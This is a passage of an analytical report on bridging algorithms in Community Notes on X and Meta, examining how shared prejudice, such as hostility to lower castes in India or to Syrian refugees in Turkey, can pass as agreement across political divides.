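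Giving less weight to omission is harder to defend from a minority's point of view. The Board cites research on five prominent X accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 riots in Britain, when crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers after the Southport stabbings. The accounts' posts drew more than 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, one received a note. Notes often take many hours to appear, which may explain much of this, but a later note would not have helped people who were in danger that week.

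### Replies to the single-axis objection

Some of the experts the Board consulted thought the objection set too high a standard. In their view, X's team meant the algorithm to find limited areas of agreement across viewpoints, not to capture every division in a society, and notes based on such agreement can add useful context even where many divisions overlap. This fairly answers the complaint that the system leaves most disputes alone, but it doesn't address cases where opposing sides agree because they dislike the same minority.

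Experts on bridging algorithms also told the Board that there is no technical barrier to modelling several axes at once. The Board accepts this and says that where Meta should hold back Community Notes depends partly on whether it models more than one axis. Extra axes would help the religious minority in the example above, provided that its members rate enough notes for the model to detect them as a group. The refits of X's data suggest that a designer who chooses the number of axes by predictive accuracy may well stop before adding one that captures a small group.

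The Board could not test any of this on Meta's platforms. Meta gave it high-level American figures in confidence, such as the numbers of contributors and notes, and the Board extrapolated from research on X. Meta's own preparation for the American launch was a US-only literature review on questions such as whether notes are accurate and whether the public finds them legitimate. Nobody has measured how often shared prejudice affects notes on Facebook or Instagram, so the argument about it rests on how the algorithm works and on a few reported cases.

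### Meta's reply and the test in Latin America

In its opinion, the Board formally recommended only that Meta send it the criteria or risk matrix for the expansion every six months, with evidence of how the company had applied them to each country. In its response, updated on 5 June 2026, Meta said it was "implementing in part". It promised to keep the Board informed of "any criteria we consider", said that these might include a risk matrix, and acknowledged the advice to give more weight to harms that notes create. It did not commit to modelling more than one axis and did not mention minorities.

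Three months later, on 9 September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Mexico, Guatemala and Argentina. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that the public would not see notes during the test, that professional fact-checking would continue for now, and that Meta gave no date for the full launch. The next day, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement crediting Meta with testing before it expanded. They added that the risk factors described in the Board's opinion "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries, and that they had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria.

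According to OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026), the International Fact-Checking Network objected to four countries, citing repression in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and long instability in Venezuela. None of these objections concerns a group that both sides of a country's politics neglect. Indigenous people may be such a group in parts of the region. Millions of people in Bolivia, Guatemala, Paraguay and Peru speak an Indigenous language, but when the Board wrote its opinion, Meta's system worked in six languages, including Spanish but no Indigenous language.

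Meta hopes that notes will eventually replace its fact-checking programme, in which 14 organisations in the region take part, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers. In an appeal in La Nación's *Verificadores de 20 países piden a plataformas, gobiernos y financiadores*, the network warns that the announced replacement could dismantle professional fact-checking capacity. Unlike a note, a fact-check can correct a falsehood about an off-axis group without winning over either camp. This is only a partial safeguard, because the Board has found that fact-checkers never review the great majority of the posts in their queues.

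The figures Meta published with the announcement don't show whether notes serve minorities well. In the United States, it had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that the totals reveal little about effectiveness. They also don't show which posts got notes or which accurate notes went unpublished. Meta could use the hidden test to check whether any notes the algorithm would have published malign a minority, and whether any it rejected were accurate corrections.

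### Which divide X's axis follows in 13 countries

Researchers can also use X's ratings to check what its axis represents abroad. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) did this for 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, the published version of the study behind the American figures given earlier. They fitted a single-factor model to the ratings from all countries together and compared the result with a measure of ideology that does not use notes.

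That measure comes from the members of parliament whom people follow on X. People who follow the same politicians probably share some of their politics, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a statistical method called correspondence analysis to place their accounts close together. The first direction it finds best explains who follows whom, and they treat it as the country's main political divide. They then used an expert survey of political parties to place the same accounts on two scales, one running from left to right and the other measuring hostility to elites and institutions.

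Contributors to Community Notes are anonymous, so nobody can look up a rater's politics. The comparison instead uses the accounts that wrote the posts. If X's factor follows a political scale, notes on posts from one end should mostly have positive factors and notes on posts from the other end negative ones. The score below is the chance that the scale correctly orders two accounts whose notes mostly have opposite signs. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect match 1.

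| Country | Main political divide | Left-right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Across all 13 countries, the average score for the main divide is about 0.81, almost the same as in the United States. X's factor therefore matches the main political divide about as well abroad as at home, which counts in the algorithm's favour. The nature of that divide varies by country. In France the factor follows left and right and has little to do with attitudes to elites. In Argentina it follows attitudes to elites much more closely than left and right. In Brazil the main divide predicts the factor better than the two named scales do together (0.83 against 0.77), so the factor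 captures something there that the study does not name. The three American scores are identical, presumably because a scale built from the positions of two parties can only order people in one way or its reverse.

Argentina and Mexico are both in Meta's test. If Meta's contributors there rate notes the way X's contributors do, a note in Argentina will mostly need approval from both people who trust elites and people who don't. Approval from both the left and the right might not be enough, or even necessary.

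The factor's match with politics does not answer the Board's objection, because the measure it is checked against also comes from party politics. A division that no party represents, such as one between an Indigenous minority and everyone else, would not show up clearly in who follows which politician. The factor could score well in a country and still miss that division entirely. Andreou and Sirivianos make the related point that the study takes the single factor as given. The study can establish which divide the factor follows, but not how many other divides there are among people.

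### What goes without a note

An algorithm that requires agreement across the main divide will publish few notes on topics that activate that divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and weeks, from a month before each vote to a week after it. In the United States in 2024, X published 6.9% of election notes and 14.7% of all notes. The gaps were smaller in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany in 2025 (8.6% against 11.9%). Comparisons between countries need care because the keywords used to identify election notes differ, and the British list includes words as broad as "economy" and "England".

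Plainly false claims can go uncorrected in this way. During the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026, a rumour spread on X that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X published none of them, according to the researcher DiResta in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

Posts about minorities also tend to go without a published note. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted political posts by topic, equality was one of the three topics with the lowest share of posts carrying a published note. The words most typical of that topic include "trans", "black" and "racism". People delete many posts after a note appears on them, which distorts this count, but a separate comparison of the notes' wording avoids the problem. Published notes contain the word "trans" unusually rarely in Britain, "racism"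 in France, and "Muslim" and "Hindu" in India. These are signs of omission, though the words alone don't show whether a note corrects a smear or repeats it.

Of posts unrelated to politics, 18.5% had a published note, compared with 11.9% of political ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti offer one possible explanation, which is the Board's soccer example in reverse. Because most notes are political, the axis probably records raters' politics and not which team they support. A left-wing fan and a right-wing fan of the same team may then approve a note together, and the algorithm counts their agreement as a bridge. The researchers can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as greater consensus on non-political subjects. If it is right, the algorithm could also count agreement between left-wing and right-wing raters of the same religion as a bridge when the note is about a different religion.

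### Moving the model to another country

The sign of the factor is a clue to how one country's ratings influence another's. Reversing the sign of every rater's and every note's factor would not change any prediction, so if nobody rated notes from more than one country, left-wing raters could end up positive in one country and negative in another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same orientation in all 13 countries they studied. If each country's orientation were an independent coin toss, all 13 would match about once in 4,096 times. They attribute the match to people who rate notes from more than one country, most often American notes. Of the people who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one.

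Such raters tie the countries together, and that can cause trouble where the local division is unlike the American one. Suppose a woman has rated 40 American notes and 10 local ones. Her American ratings alone would place her at +0.8, and her local ratings alone would place her at −0.4. The model allows her a single position. If all the notes have factors of the same size, and one ignores the small penalty, it puts her at +0.56:

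$\dfrac{40 \times 0.8 - 10 \times 0.4}{50} = 0.56$

She is now on the wrong side for every local note. A neighbour who agrees with her about local matters but not about Trump would look like her opponent, and a hostile note they both like would appear to have support from both sides.

It is unclear how often this happens. A single American note was enough to put someone in the 59.6%, and X runs separate models for newer countries and for communities that don't speak English, which should limit the effect. The pooled model also did well on the main divides of the 13 countries, as one would expect if those divides are similar enough to the American one that the same people take the same side on both. The calculation applies where the divides are less similar, and Meta would do better there to fit a model to local ratings alone, if it can recruit enough raters.

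Those places are mostly missing from the evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti began with 23 countries and kept those in which at least 1,000 accounts with a known ideology had received notes. This excluded Nigeria and South Africa. India was not among the 23, although it is one of the ten countries with the most notes.

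## Notes about caste on X in India in 2026

In early 2026, contributors in India approved a series of notes attacking policies meant to help lower castes. The notes appeared under posts by the country's leaders. They may be a real instance of the 100-rater example, but nobody has established which divide X's factor follows in India.

### Caste, reservations and the university rules

Caste is a hereditary social ranking. At the bottom are Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. Indian law lists them as Scheduled Castes, tribal communities as Scheduled Tribes, and many other disadvantaged castes as Other Backward Classes. The state reserves roughly 16%, 8% and 27% of places in public universities and government jobs for these groups respectively, according to Prasanna in *'Reservation Hatao Andolan' gets caste and merit wrong*. She argues that these reservations are meant to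 end exclusion, not poverty, since a temple may still turn away a rich Dalit.

Everyone else belongs to the "general category", which is largely upper-caste. Poorer people in this category have a smaller quota of their own. The Supreme Court of India (2022) upheld an amendment that lets the state reserve up to 10% of places for them.

The listed groups together make up a majority of Indians. In the 2011 census, the Scheduled Castes and Tribes were about a quarter of the population, and most estimates put the Other Backward Classes above 40%. If bridging failed these groups, it was because few of their members rate notes, or because the raters among them don't agree with each other.

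The notes followed a dispute over rules against campus discrimination, which the University Grants Commission, India's higher education regulator, issued on 13 January 2026. The rules require equity committees, "equity squads" and deadlines for handling complaints, according to The Quint. They also define caste discrimination as discrimination against members of the three listed groups, so a general-category student could not complain of it. Upper-caste groups said this would invite false accusations. Some leaders of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, resigned over the rules, according to Madhyamam's *Upper-caste groups allege bias in UGC equity regulations, BJP offers reassurance*. On 29 January the Supreme Court suspended the rules, citing ambiguities and possible misuse.

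### What appeared under the posts

Contributors can see proposed notes that X has not published, so a screenshot of a hostile note doesn't prove that the public saw it. The evidence that X published a note varies from post to post.

| Post | Main claim in the notes | Published to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| President Murmu, 28 January | The head of state must serve all citizens | Apparently yes; still visible in April |
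| Modi, 14 February | Policies for the listed groups violate the constitution | Apparently yes; gone by April |
| Home Minister Amit Shah, February | A "first right" for disadvantaged groups violates equality | Yes, at least four notes; other drafts were not |
| Modi, 11 April | The reformer Jyotiba Phule was "anti-Hindu" | Unknown |

The record is clearest for Shah. At the launch of a new food-ration scheme, he said that Modi had given the poor, Dalits, backward classes and tribal people the "first right" to the country's resources. NewsDrum found at least four notes on his post with the status "currently rated helpful" and the label "shown on X". The writer of one cited Article 14 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law, and objected to "step-motherly treatment" of the general category. The writer of another called the remark "appeasement" of the listed groups and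 alleged a clear violation of Articles 14 and 15. X was not showing other drafts with similar arguments, which still needed more ratings.

Droupadi Murmu, India's first president from a tribal community, told parliament on 28 January that the government was working with "full sensitivity" for Dalits, backward classes and tribal communities, ThePrint reports. A note under her post that day said that a president has to serve every citizen, not a particular constituency. It was still visible in April, according to Hindustan Times' *Government seeks X Community Notes oversight with IT Rules tweaks*. The note under Modi's video of 14 February was gone by then. The newspaper reports that the government had complained to X about notes on several leaders' posts, but it does not say why this one disappeared. X may have removed it in response to a complaint, but a note also disappears if its writer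 deletes it or later ratings pull it below the threshold.

The notes on Modi's tribute to Phule, a nineteenth-century campaigner against caste, were cruder. One contributor described Phule as "anti-Hindu to the core". The Telegraph India observes that the notes seemed to come from the BJP's own base. Neither it nor The Observer Post reports whether the algorithm approved the notes, so for now they are evidence only of what some contributors wrote.

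### Agreement about caste across party lines

Raters who disagree about the BJP may agree about caste, and few Dalit, tribal and lower-caste people rate notes. The algorithm would then treat a view common among upper-caste users as agreement across the political divide.

Indian contributors seem to divide over party politics. During the 2024 election they mostly argued over posts about Modi's attacks on the opposition Congress party, according to BOOM's *X's Community Notes Struggles To Curb Misinformation In Indian Election*. Modi and the BJP alleged that Congress would take resources from lower castes and give them to Muslims. News organisations disputed this, but Community Notes failed to correct it, as Deep and Krishan reported. A party divide would explain why notes failed on that subject and succeeded against caste policy two years later. The comparison is loose, because X had only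 just admitted Indian contributors in 2024.

Samos also gives some evidence of agreement across the divide, writing in *Why UGC's Equity Rules Have Become a Flashpoint for Savarna Anxiety* that the university rules angered upper-caste (Savarna) groups "across the ideological spectrum". But he is describing public opinion, and the people who rated these notes may not resemble the public.

Nobody has published the caste of X's raters. TIA (2025), in a comment to the Oversight Board, counted only 389 contributors in Hindi, about 0.1% of the total. Most Indian contributors therefore probably use English, which upper-caste Indians are more likely to speak well. A shortage of lower-caste raters is therefore plausible, but this evidence is indirect.

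The shortage would have to be severe. Under the assumptions of the 100-rater example, a note that both camps approve and a share $s$ of raters reject has an intercept of about $0.5 - s$. At the 2022 threshold of 0.40, a tenth of the raters can block it. So if every rater from the listed groups rejected the notes on Shah's post, those raters made up less than a tenth of the total, although the groups are a majority of the country. Alternatively, some of them may have approved the notes. The Other Backward Classes include many castes with different interests, and their members need not all rate a note the same way.

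The two camps could also approve the same note for different reasons. Times Higher Education's *India's new caste bias regulations have resulted in turmoil* reports that most upper-caste activists vote for the BJP. They might approve a note because they dislike the policy, while the BJP's opponents approve it because it embarrasses a BJP minister. The algorithm can't distinguish this from agreement about caste. Lower castes would be just as exposed to harm, even if half of the approving raters had nothing against them.

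### An organised campaign

Chaudhary, in *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking*, alleges that a coordinated right-wing faction got the notes published. He wrote the article for The Mooknayak, a news site that covers Dalit and tribal affairs. By his account, members build a good record as raters and then target chosen posts together, and they celebrate Community Notes as the "fifth pillar of democracy". He shows screenshots of notes under posts by Shah, Murmu and others, including a note that uses a caste slur against the activist Laxman Yadav, but he has no rating data.

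Upper-caste organisations were coordinating at the time. The Mooknayak's *UGC Equity Regulations 2026 Spark Polarized Debate* reports that several of them formed a committee in Jaipur on 20 January to unite general-category groups across India. Kirasur and Jhaver studied 50 X accounts that promoted upper-caste interests or the caste system, and found that the accounts' methods included hashtag campaigns, according to Rutgers' *Understanding how Computing Technologies Contribute to the Marginalization of Lower Castes*. Neither source connects this activity to Community Notes.

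Chaudhary's account of the mechanism is incomplete. He writes that people often estimate that 500 to 600 rapid ratings will get a note published, and advises opponents to outvote it. But the algorithm doesn't use a plain count. Suppose 600 people at +1 on the axis approve a note, nobody else rates it, and their ratings are 0.5 higher than expected. With the 2022 penalties, the best fit for the note's intercept $i$ and factor $f$ has

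$i + f \approx 0.5, \qquad 0.15\,i = 0.03\,f$

which gives an intercept of about 0.08, far below 0.40.

A campaign could still succeed with a few accounts on the other side. If six of the 600 are at −1, the intercept rises to almost 0.50. Organisers could place accounts there by having them rate notes on other subjects as the opposing camp does. But this works only while the real members of that camp don't rate the note. If 100 of them reject it, the intercept falls to about 0.03.

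This calculation leaves out X's later safeguards, but it suggests that an organised campaign can succeed only if people on the other side of the axis also approve of the notes or don't rate them. A campaign that recruited upper-caste supporters of rival parties would get that approval without deception, and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement about caste.

### An argument about the constitution

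The notes may also have passed because raters of different politics found a legal point useful. This explanation best fits the note on Murmu's post, since a president must serve all citizens and people can accept that whatever they think of reservations. Several notes on Shah's post also cited the constitution, and one linked to a legal reference. The Supreme Court's decision to suspend the university rules shows that objections to them were not merely a cover for prejudice.

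The claim that policies for lower castes violate Articles 14 and 15 is much weaker. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate "on grounds only of" caste (UN Women, *Constitution of India 1949, as amended to 2023*), but clause 4 allows special provisions for the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and other disadvantaged classes. Dubey and Shankar (2026) explain in *Eliminating Caste Discrimination in India's Higher Education* that Indian courts have long rejected a purely arithmetical idea of equality. They defend the university rules' focus on historically disadvantaged groups but criticise the rules for omitting discrimination based on language, ethnicity and economic hardship.

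Someone who saw only the note on Modi's video would have read that the policies were unconstitutional, but not that the constitution expressly allows measures of this kind. The note was misleading, even if the people who approved it were sincere. A legal argument can't explain all of the notes, however. Chaudhary writes that one note, which appeared publicly on a post by Shah, mockingly called Modi his father.

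### What the ratings could settle

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of these raters' factors, but the data are public. Each record contains the note, the rater's pseudonym, the time and the rating. For example, a record in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) shows that at 08:33 on 19 December 2024, an unnamed participant rated a note about an earlier controversy involving Shah as helpful. X's records of note status could also show whether X ever published the Phule notes.

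A researcher would first need to infer each rater's position from their ratings of Indian notes on other subjects. Using the caste notes would be circular, and using American notes could put raters on the wrong side of an Indian dispute. Once the positions are known, the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in the ratings |
|---|---|
| Agreement about caste | People who clash over BJP and Congress notes approve these together, wherever they appear |
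| Wish to embarrass the government | The BJP's opponents stop approving when the same argument appears under an opposition politician's post |
| Organised campaign | The same accounts rate many of these notes within minutes, more often than on other fast-moving stories |
| Constitutional argument | Legal notes do far better than abusive ones, and the same raters also approve notes citing Article 15's exception |

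The comparison with other fast-moving stories matters because angry people also arrive in bursts without anyone organising them. A more basic problem is that the data don't record caste, so even a small set of people who consistently rejected these notes might be Dalits or upper-caste supporters of reservations. A voluntary survey of contributors could help fill this gap.

What X should do depends on why the notes passed. If they passed because few lower-caste people rate notes, recruiting more of them could work quickly, since a tenth of the raters may be enough to block a note. If organisers coordinated the ratings, recruiting would help less, because they can add accounts of their own, and X would have to look for accounts that act together. If raters sincerely found the legal argument useful, someone could write a note that cites the exception in Article 15, but it would need approval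 from many of the same people.

### The government's draft rules

On 30 March 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft changes to its rules for online platforms. The changes would give the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which oversees news publishers and streaming services, authority over ordinary users' posts about news and current affairs. An official told Hindustan Times that this could cover Community Notes. The government could then order X to remove a note it considered unlawful. Asked whether a note correcting a minister would qualify, the official said it "potentially could".

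The ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that the changes were "only clarificatory" and gave the government no wider powers. His statement is hard to reconcile with the official's account. The India Forum's *Decoding the Amendments to India's IT Rules* points out that the draft doesn't define "news and current affairs", and that courts have already suspended parts of the scheme it would extend. Amnesty International's *India* (2026) warns that the authorities could take down content that no one has complained about.

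The ministry extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes stricter IT Rules; seeks public feedback till May 7* (2026). The change to Rule 8(1), which would cover notes, was still pending between the two ministries on 22 August. They had scheduled and cancelled at least three meetings since May, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*. No later report shows that the government has adopted the change.

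The government already has two ways to get content removed. It can order blocking on grounds such as national security and public order, and its agencies can send removal notices. A platform that ignores a notice risks becoming liable for the content. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* notes that the blocking orders are confidential. Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi's automated takedown law* reports that since February platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove content that an authority deems unlawful.

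The draft might have protected lower castes by letting the government remove a misleading claim about their constitutional position after the algorithm had approved it. But it would also let the government remove notes that give readers useful context. ThePrint (2026) reports that on 23 March Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, announced an agreement worth 250 billion rupees with a company called Puch AI. Within hours, a note quoted in The Wire's *Why the Uttar Pradesh CM Backtracked* described the company as a one-year-old startup with revenue of less than 5 million rupees a year. If that figure is right, the agreement was worth more than 50,000 times the company's annual revenue. The state later cancelled the agreement.

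The notes on caste and the note on Puch AI have little in common except that they embarrassed ruling-party politicians. Newslaundry's *Note to self* (2026) treats the draft as an attempt to stop the public correcting ministers. The interests of the government and lower castes happened to coincide on Shah's "first right" post, because the notes attacked both, but not on Laxman Yadav's post. The slur there harmed him and embarrassed no minister, so the government had less reason to act.

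Officials have also used their existing powers against people who objected to an apparent slight to a Dalit hero. In December 2024 Shah said in parliament that it had become a fashion to keep repeating the name of B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of the constitution. Many people took this as an insult. ThePrint found from government notices that an agency then asked X to remove 81 posts about the speech within 36 hours. The agency said the posts used a misleadingly clipped video, which may be true of some of them, but the government was judging a dispute between its own home minister and his critics.

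Secrecy makes such decisions hard to check. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) reports that many of the posts blocked since February were satire or came from opposition politicians. On 30 November the electronics ministry asked that platforms restricting content after a notice tell users and name the authority responsible. But the request doesn't cover the confidential blocking orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices*.

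The government could take down a harmful note, but it could not make X publish an accurate one that raters had rejected, so harm by omission would remain. The draft might even increase that harm by discouraging Dalit contributors. Officials told companies that they wanted platforms included partly to help identify users, and one said that contributors to a note could face scrutiny. A Dalit contributor who wants to correct a powerful politician has particular reason to value anonymity. If such contributors stop writing and rating notes, X loses some of the raters most likely to object to harmful notes about caste.

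## Syrian refugees in Turkey and agreement built on shared hostility

Surveys in Turkey record what supporters of each party think about Syrian refugees, whereas in India the notes about caste are public but nobody has published what the people who approved them think about caste. The Oversight Board warned that a prejudice both camps share can look like agreement that bridges their divide, and the Turkish surveys give an idea of how much agreement such a prejudice can produce. No one ran a bridging system on the survey data, so the scores below are simply calculated from people's answers.

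Syrians began fleeing to Turkey after civil war broke out in 2011. At the end of 2022, about 3.5 million had "temporary protection" there, which lets them stay without making them citizens. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, they were 3.98% of the population, almost exactly the share of group C in the 100-rater example.

### What supporters of opposed parties agreed on

Turkey's main political divide is between President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's conservative AKP and the secular CHP, the largest opposition party. The nationalist MHP sides with the AKP. The İYİ Party, also nationalist, and the left-wing, pro-Kurdish HDP were in opposition.

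*Dimensions of Polarization in Turkey* (2018), a study from Istanbul Bilgi University, is based on interviews with 2,004 adults in late 2017. Among AKP supporters, 92.9% trusted the presidency, compared with 9.3% of CHP supporters. Nearly four in five respondents would not want a daughter to marry a supporter of the party they felt most distant from. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who held each view, and the lowest of the five percentages.

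| View | AKP | CHP | HDP | MHP | İYİ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Syrians should be sent back when the war is over | 83.2 | 92.8 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 75.9 |
| The army deserves trust | 88.9 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 86.8 | 60.5 | 53.3 |
| The US is the biggest threat to Turkey | 56.8 | 54.5 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 45.9 |
| Religious lessons should be mandatory in school | 74.3 | 13.6 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 35.4 | 13.6 |
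| The Gezi protests were peaceful expressions of opinion | 10.1 | 84.0 | 64.0 | 25.6 | 65.2 | 10.1 |
| The presidential system will give Turkey a better future | 84.2 | 5.2 | 21.6 | 46.5 | 15.7 | 5.2 |

The last column shows the score under the minimum-approval rule that Remesh uses. Sending all Syrians back has by far the highest score, while the statements about the 2013 Gezi protests and Erdoğan's presidential system score about 10% or less. Multiplying the five approval rates instead, as Polis does with its groups, gives 49% for sending Syrians back and less than 1% for the Gezi statement. The university's summary, *Türkiye'de Kutuplaşmanın Boyutları Araştırması* (2018), calls the return of Syrians the widest area of agreement, with almost no distance between the parties.

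The Community Notes formula is harder to satisfy. Suppose AKP supporters sit at +1 on the axis and CHP supporters at −1, and the other assumptions of the 100-rater example hold. The intercept is then the average of the two approval rates minus 0.5:

$\dfrac{0.832 + 0.928}{2} - 0.5 = 0.38$

That is just short of the 0.40 threshold, so a system using that threshold would reject the statement. The statement would pass if average approval in the two camps rose by slightly more than two percentage points. A system that picks the item with the broadest support would choose it without any such rise.

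Wanting refugees to go home after a war is not necessarily hostile, and many Syrians want it too. But the survey statement is that *all* of them should be *sent* back, with no exception for people who would be in danger or for the 750,000 to 800,000 Syrian babies born in Turkey between 2011 and 2021. Other answers are harder to read charitably. Arab News reported on interviews from the same months in which 71% of respondents blamed Syrians for taking their jobs and 58% thought Syrians had increased the number of terrorist incidents. Bianet's *After 10 years, most people in Turkey want refugees from Syria to go back* reports a later poll in which 46.7% said they would never shop at a Syrian business.

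The agreement still held in 2020, when the university's researchers interviewed about 4,000 people and found that 86% of them, and 93% of CHP supporters, wanted Syrians to go home (summarised in Arab News, *Survey*, 2020). The parties were meanwhile fighting over a planned canal in Istanbul and the conversion of Hagia Sophia into a mosque. Duvar English's *AKP and CHP voters agree on one thing* reports that the two parties' supporters agreed on only one of 78 topics, the American threat, and does not mention Syrians. It may have used a stricter test of agreement.

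A poll reported in Duvar English's *66 percent of Turks want Syrians to be 'sent back to their country'* also found that 88% of CHP supporters were dissatisfied with the government's refugee policy, but only 46.3% of AKP supporters were. Under the minimum rule, a complaint about the policy would therefore score at most 46.3%, far below what sending Syrians back scored in 2017, so bridging would favour the demand to send refugees back over criticism of the government.

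### Why listing more groups barely helps

The table already includes the HDP, a party with many supporters from a minority. Of its supporters, 42.5% said that police stations treated their group worse than others, compared with 6.0% of AKP supporters. Yet three-quarters of HDP supporters wanted all Syrians sent back. Giving the HDP its own line lowers the statement's score from 83.2% to 75.9%, which still leaves it in first place. Probably only a separate line for Syrians would lower the score much further.

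In an early survey, the Turkish polling company KONDA found that conservative groups tended to see Syrian refugees as fellow believers, while more secular groups worried that the refugees would never leave. By 2017, however, the difference between AKP and CHP supporters was less than ten percentage points. A member of the Agora Association told disorient that even left-wing parties had struggled to develop a rights-based approach to migration.

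*The Effects of Attitudes Towards Immigrants on Party Preference* compares Turkey with other countries and finds that negative attitudes towards immigrants are much more common in Turkey but only weakly affect party choice there. An axis based on party conflict will therefore carry almost no information about who dislikes Syrians.

A second axis might carry some. About 14% of respondents in 2017 did not agree that all Syrians should go, and they would be easier for a model to detect than Syrians themselves. By the earlier formula, a group of 14% contributes about three times as much variation as one of 4%. An axis with these dissenters at one end could stop a hostile statement but, like a topic model on X, it would not help a correction pass. (The 14% also includes people who had no opinion, so the real number of potential defenders is smaller.)

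### After the fall of the Assad government

Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, on 8 December 2024. The statement that scored well in 2017 applied "when the war is over", and many people in Turkey think that condition has now been met. The Yeniçağ column *Kendimiz işe ve aşa muhtaçken, neden mülteci tutuyoruz?* argues that the reason for keeping Syrians ended with the war. A bridging system that adopted the statement in 2017 would have approved a plan for a later date, which would now apply to every Syrian who stayed.

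Between 9 December 2024 and 31 October 2026, 775,389 Syrians returned voluntarily, by the interior minister's count in Türkiye Gazetesi's *İçişleri Bakanı Mustafa Çiftçi son veriyi açıkladı* (2026). The number under temporary protection has fallen from 3.74 million in 2021 to 2.19 million, according to Haberler's *Türkiye'de geçici korumadaki Suriyeli sayısı 2 milyon 194 bin 517'ye geriledi* (2026).

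Daily Sabah's *Between returning to Syria and staying in Türkiye* quotes President Erdoğan as saying that Turkey will not "make the mistake of forcibly sending anyone back", but pressure on the Syrians who remain is growing. BirGün's *Göçmenler ne dönebiliyor ne de kalabiliyor* describes a three-stage plan that began on 1 January 2026. First, Syrians have to contribute to the cost of their health care. The government then phases out temporary protection, so anyone who wants to stay needs a residence permit, whose conditions include a regular income, a valid job and a bank guarantee. Finally, people who leave receive money. BirGün cites an estimate that more than 500,000 Syrians work without registration, and many of them would presumably struggle to prove that they have a job.

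Still, the government has stopped short of what 83% of its own supporters wanted in 2017. In a doctoral thesis, *Boşluklar ve Geri Teplemer Arasında*, Apaydın (2025) found anti-immigrant sentiment across party lines but only a limited electoral backlash, which may be why the government could hold back. Whatever protection Syrians had came from politicians who could disregard a view shared by their own and their opponents' voters, and bridging those voters' opinions would have removed that protection.

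The party divide is as deep as ever. Nearly two-thirds of the ruling alliance's voters thought the arrest of Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, was right, against less than a tenth of voters for the CHP and for DEM, the HDP's successor, according to the research company Rawest (2025). The migration findings in *2024 Türkiye Toplumsal Değerler Araştırması Göç Raporu* (Engin, Demirci and colleagues, 2026) come from a 2024 survey, so it is unclear how the end of the war changed those opinions. The departure of so many Syrians may have softened attitudes toward those who remain, or the end of the war may have hardened them.

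### Kurds, and a camp that objects

Kurds are a useful second case because they have their own party, the HDP. In 2017 the university asked people to rate politicians out of ten. HDP supporters gave their leader, Selahattin Demirtaş, 8.2. AKP supporters gave him 0.5 and CHP supporters 1.2, so the main camps shared a dislike here too. This is weaker evidence than the question about Syrians, because disliking a politician is different from disliking a people, and CHP supporters rated Erdoğan about as low, at 1.1.

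The 2020 survey covered an issue closer to the interests of Kurds themselves: education in Kurdish children's mother tongue. Supporters of all the other parties disagreed with HDP supporters on it. A statement against such education could score well if the designer listed only the AKP and the CHP, but it would probably score badly if the list included the HDP, because this time the minority's own party objects.

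Kurds had allies in opposing trustees, the officials the government has appointed to replace elected mayors in Kurdish-led municipalities. Half of the population opposed this practice in 2020, as did supporters of the opposition parties. A statement in favour of trustees might have won or lost a plain vote, but it would have failed under bridging between the AKP and the CHP. The opposition had its own reason to object, since the government was also obstructing opposition mayors elsewhere, but it had no comparable stake in Kurdish schooling.

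The 2017 survey shows a similar difference broken down by party. Asked which party's supporters they felt most distant from, 53% of respondents named the HDP's, including 65% of AKP supporters and 80% of MHP supporters. But 62% of CHP supporters named the AKP's, so at most 38% could have named the HDP's. A majority vote would have singled out HDP supporters, while the minimum rule would have scored that answer at 38% or less. Because people could name only one party, though, some CHP supporters may have disliked HDP supporters nearly as much as AKP supporters.

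The Turkish pattern may not hold for migrants elsewhere either. When Andreou and Sirivianos refit X's ratings, immigration was the topic that most divided raters along the main axis. One camp will therefore often block a hostile note about migrants, and the other will often block a correction.

### Whether raters would call a hostile note helpful

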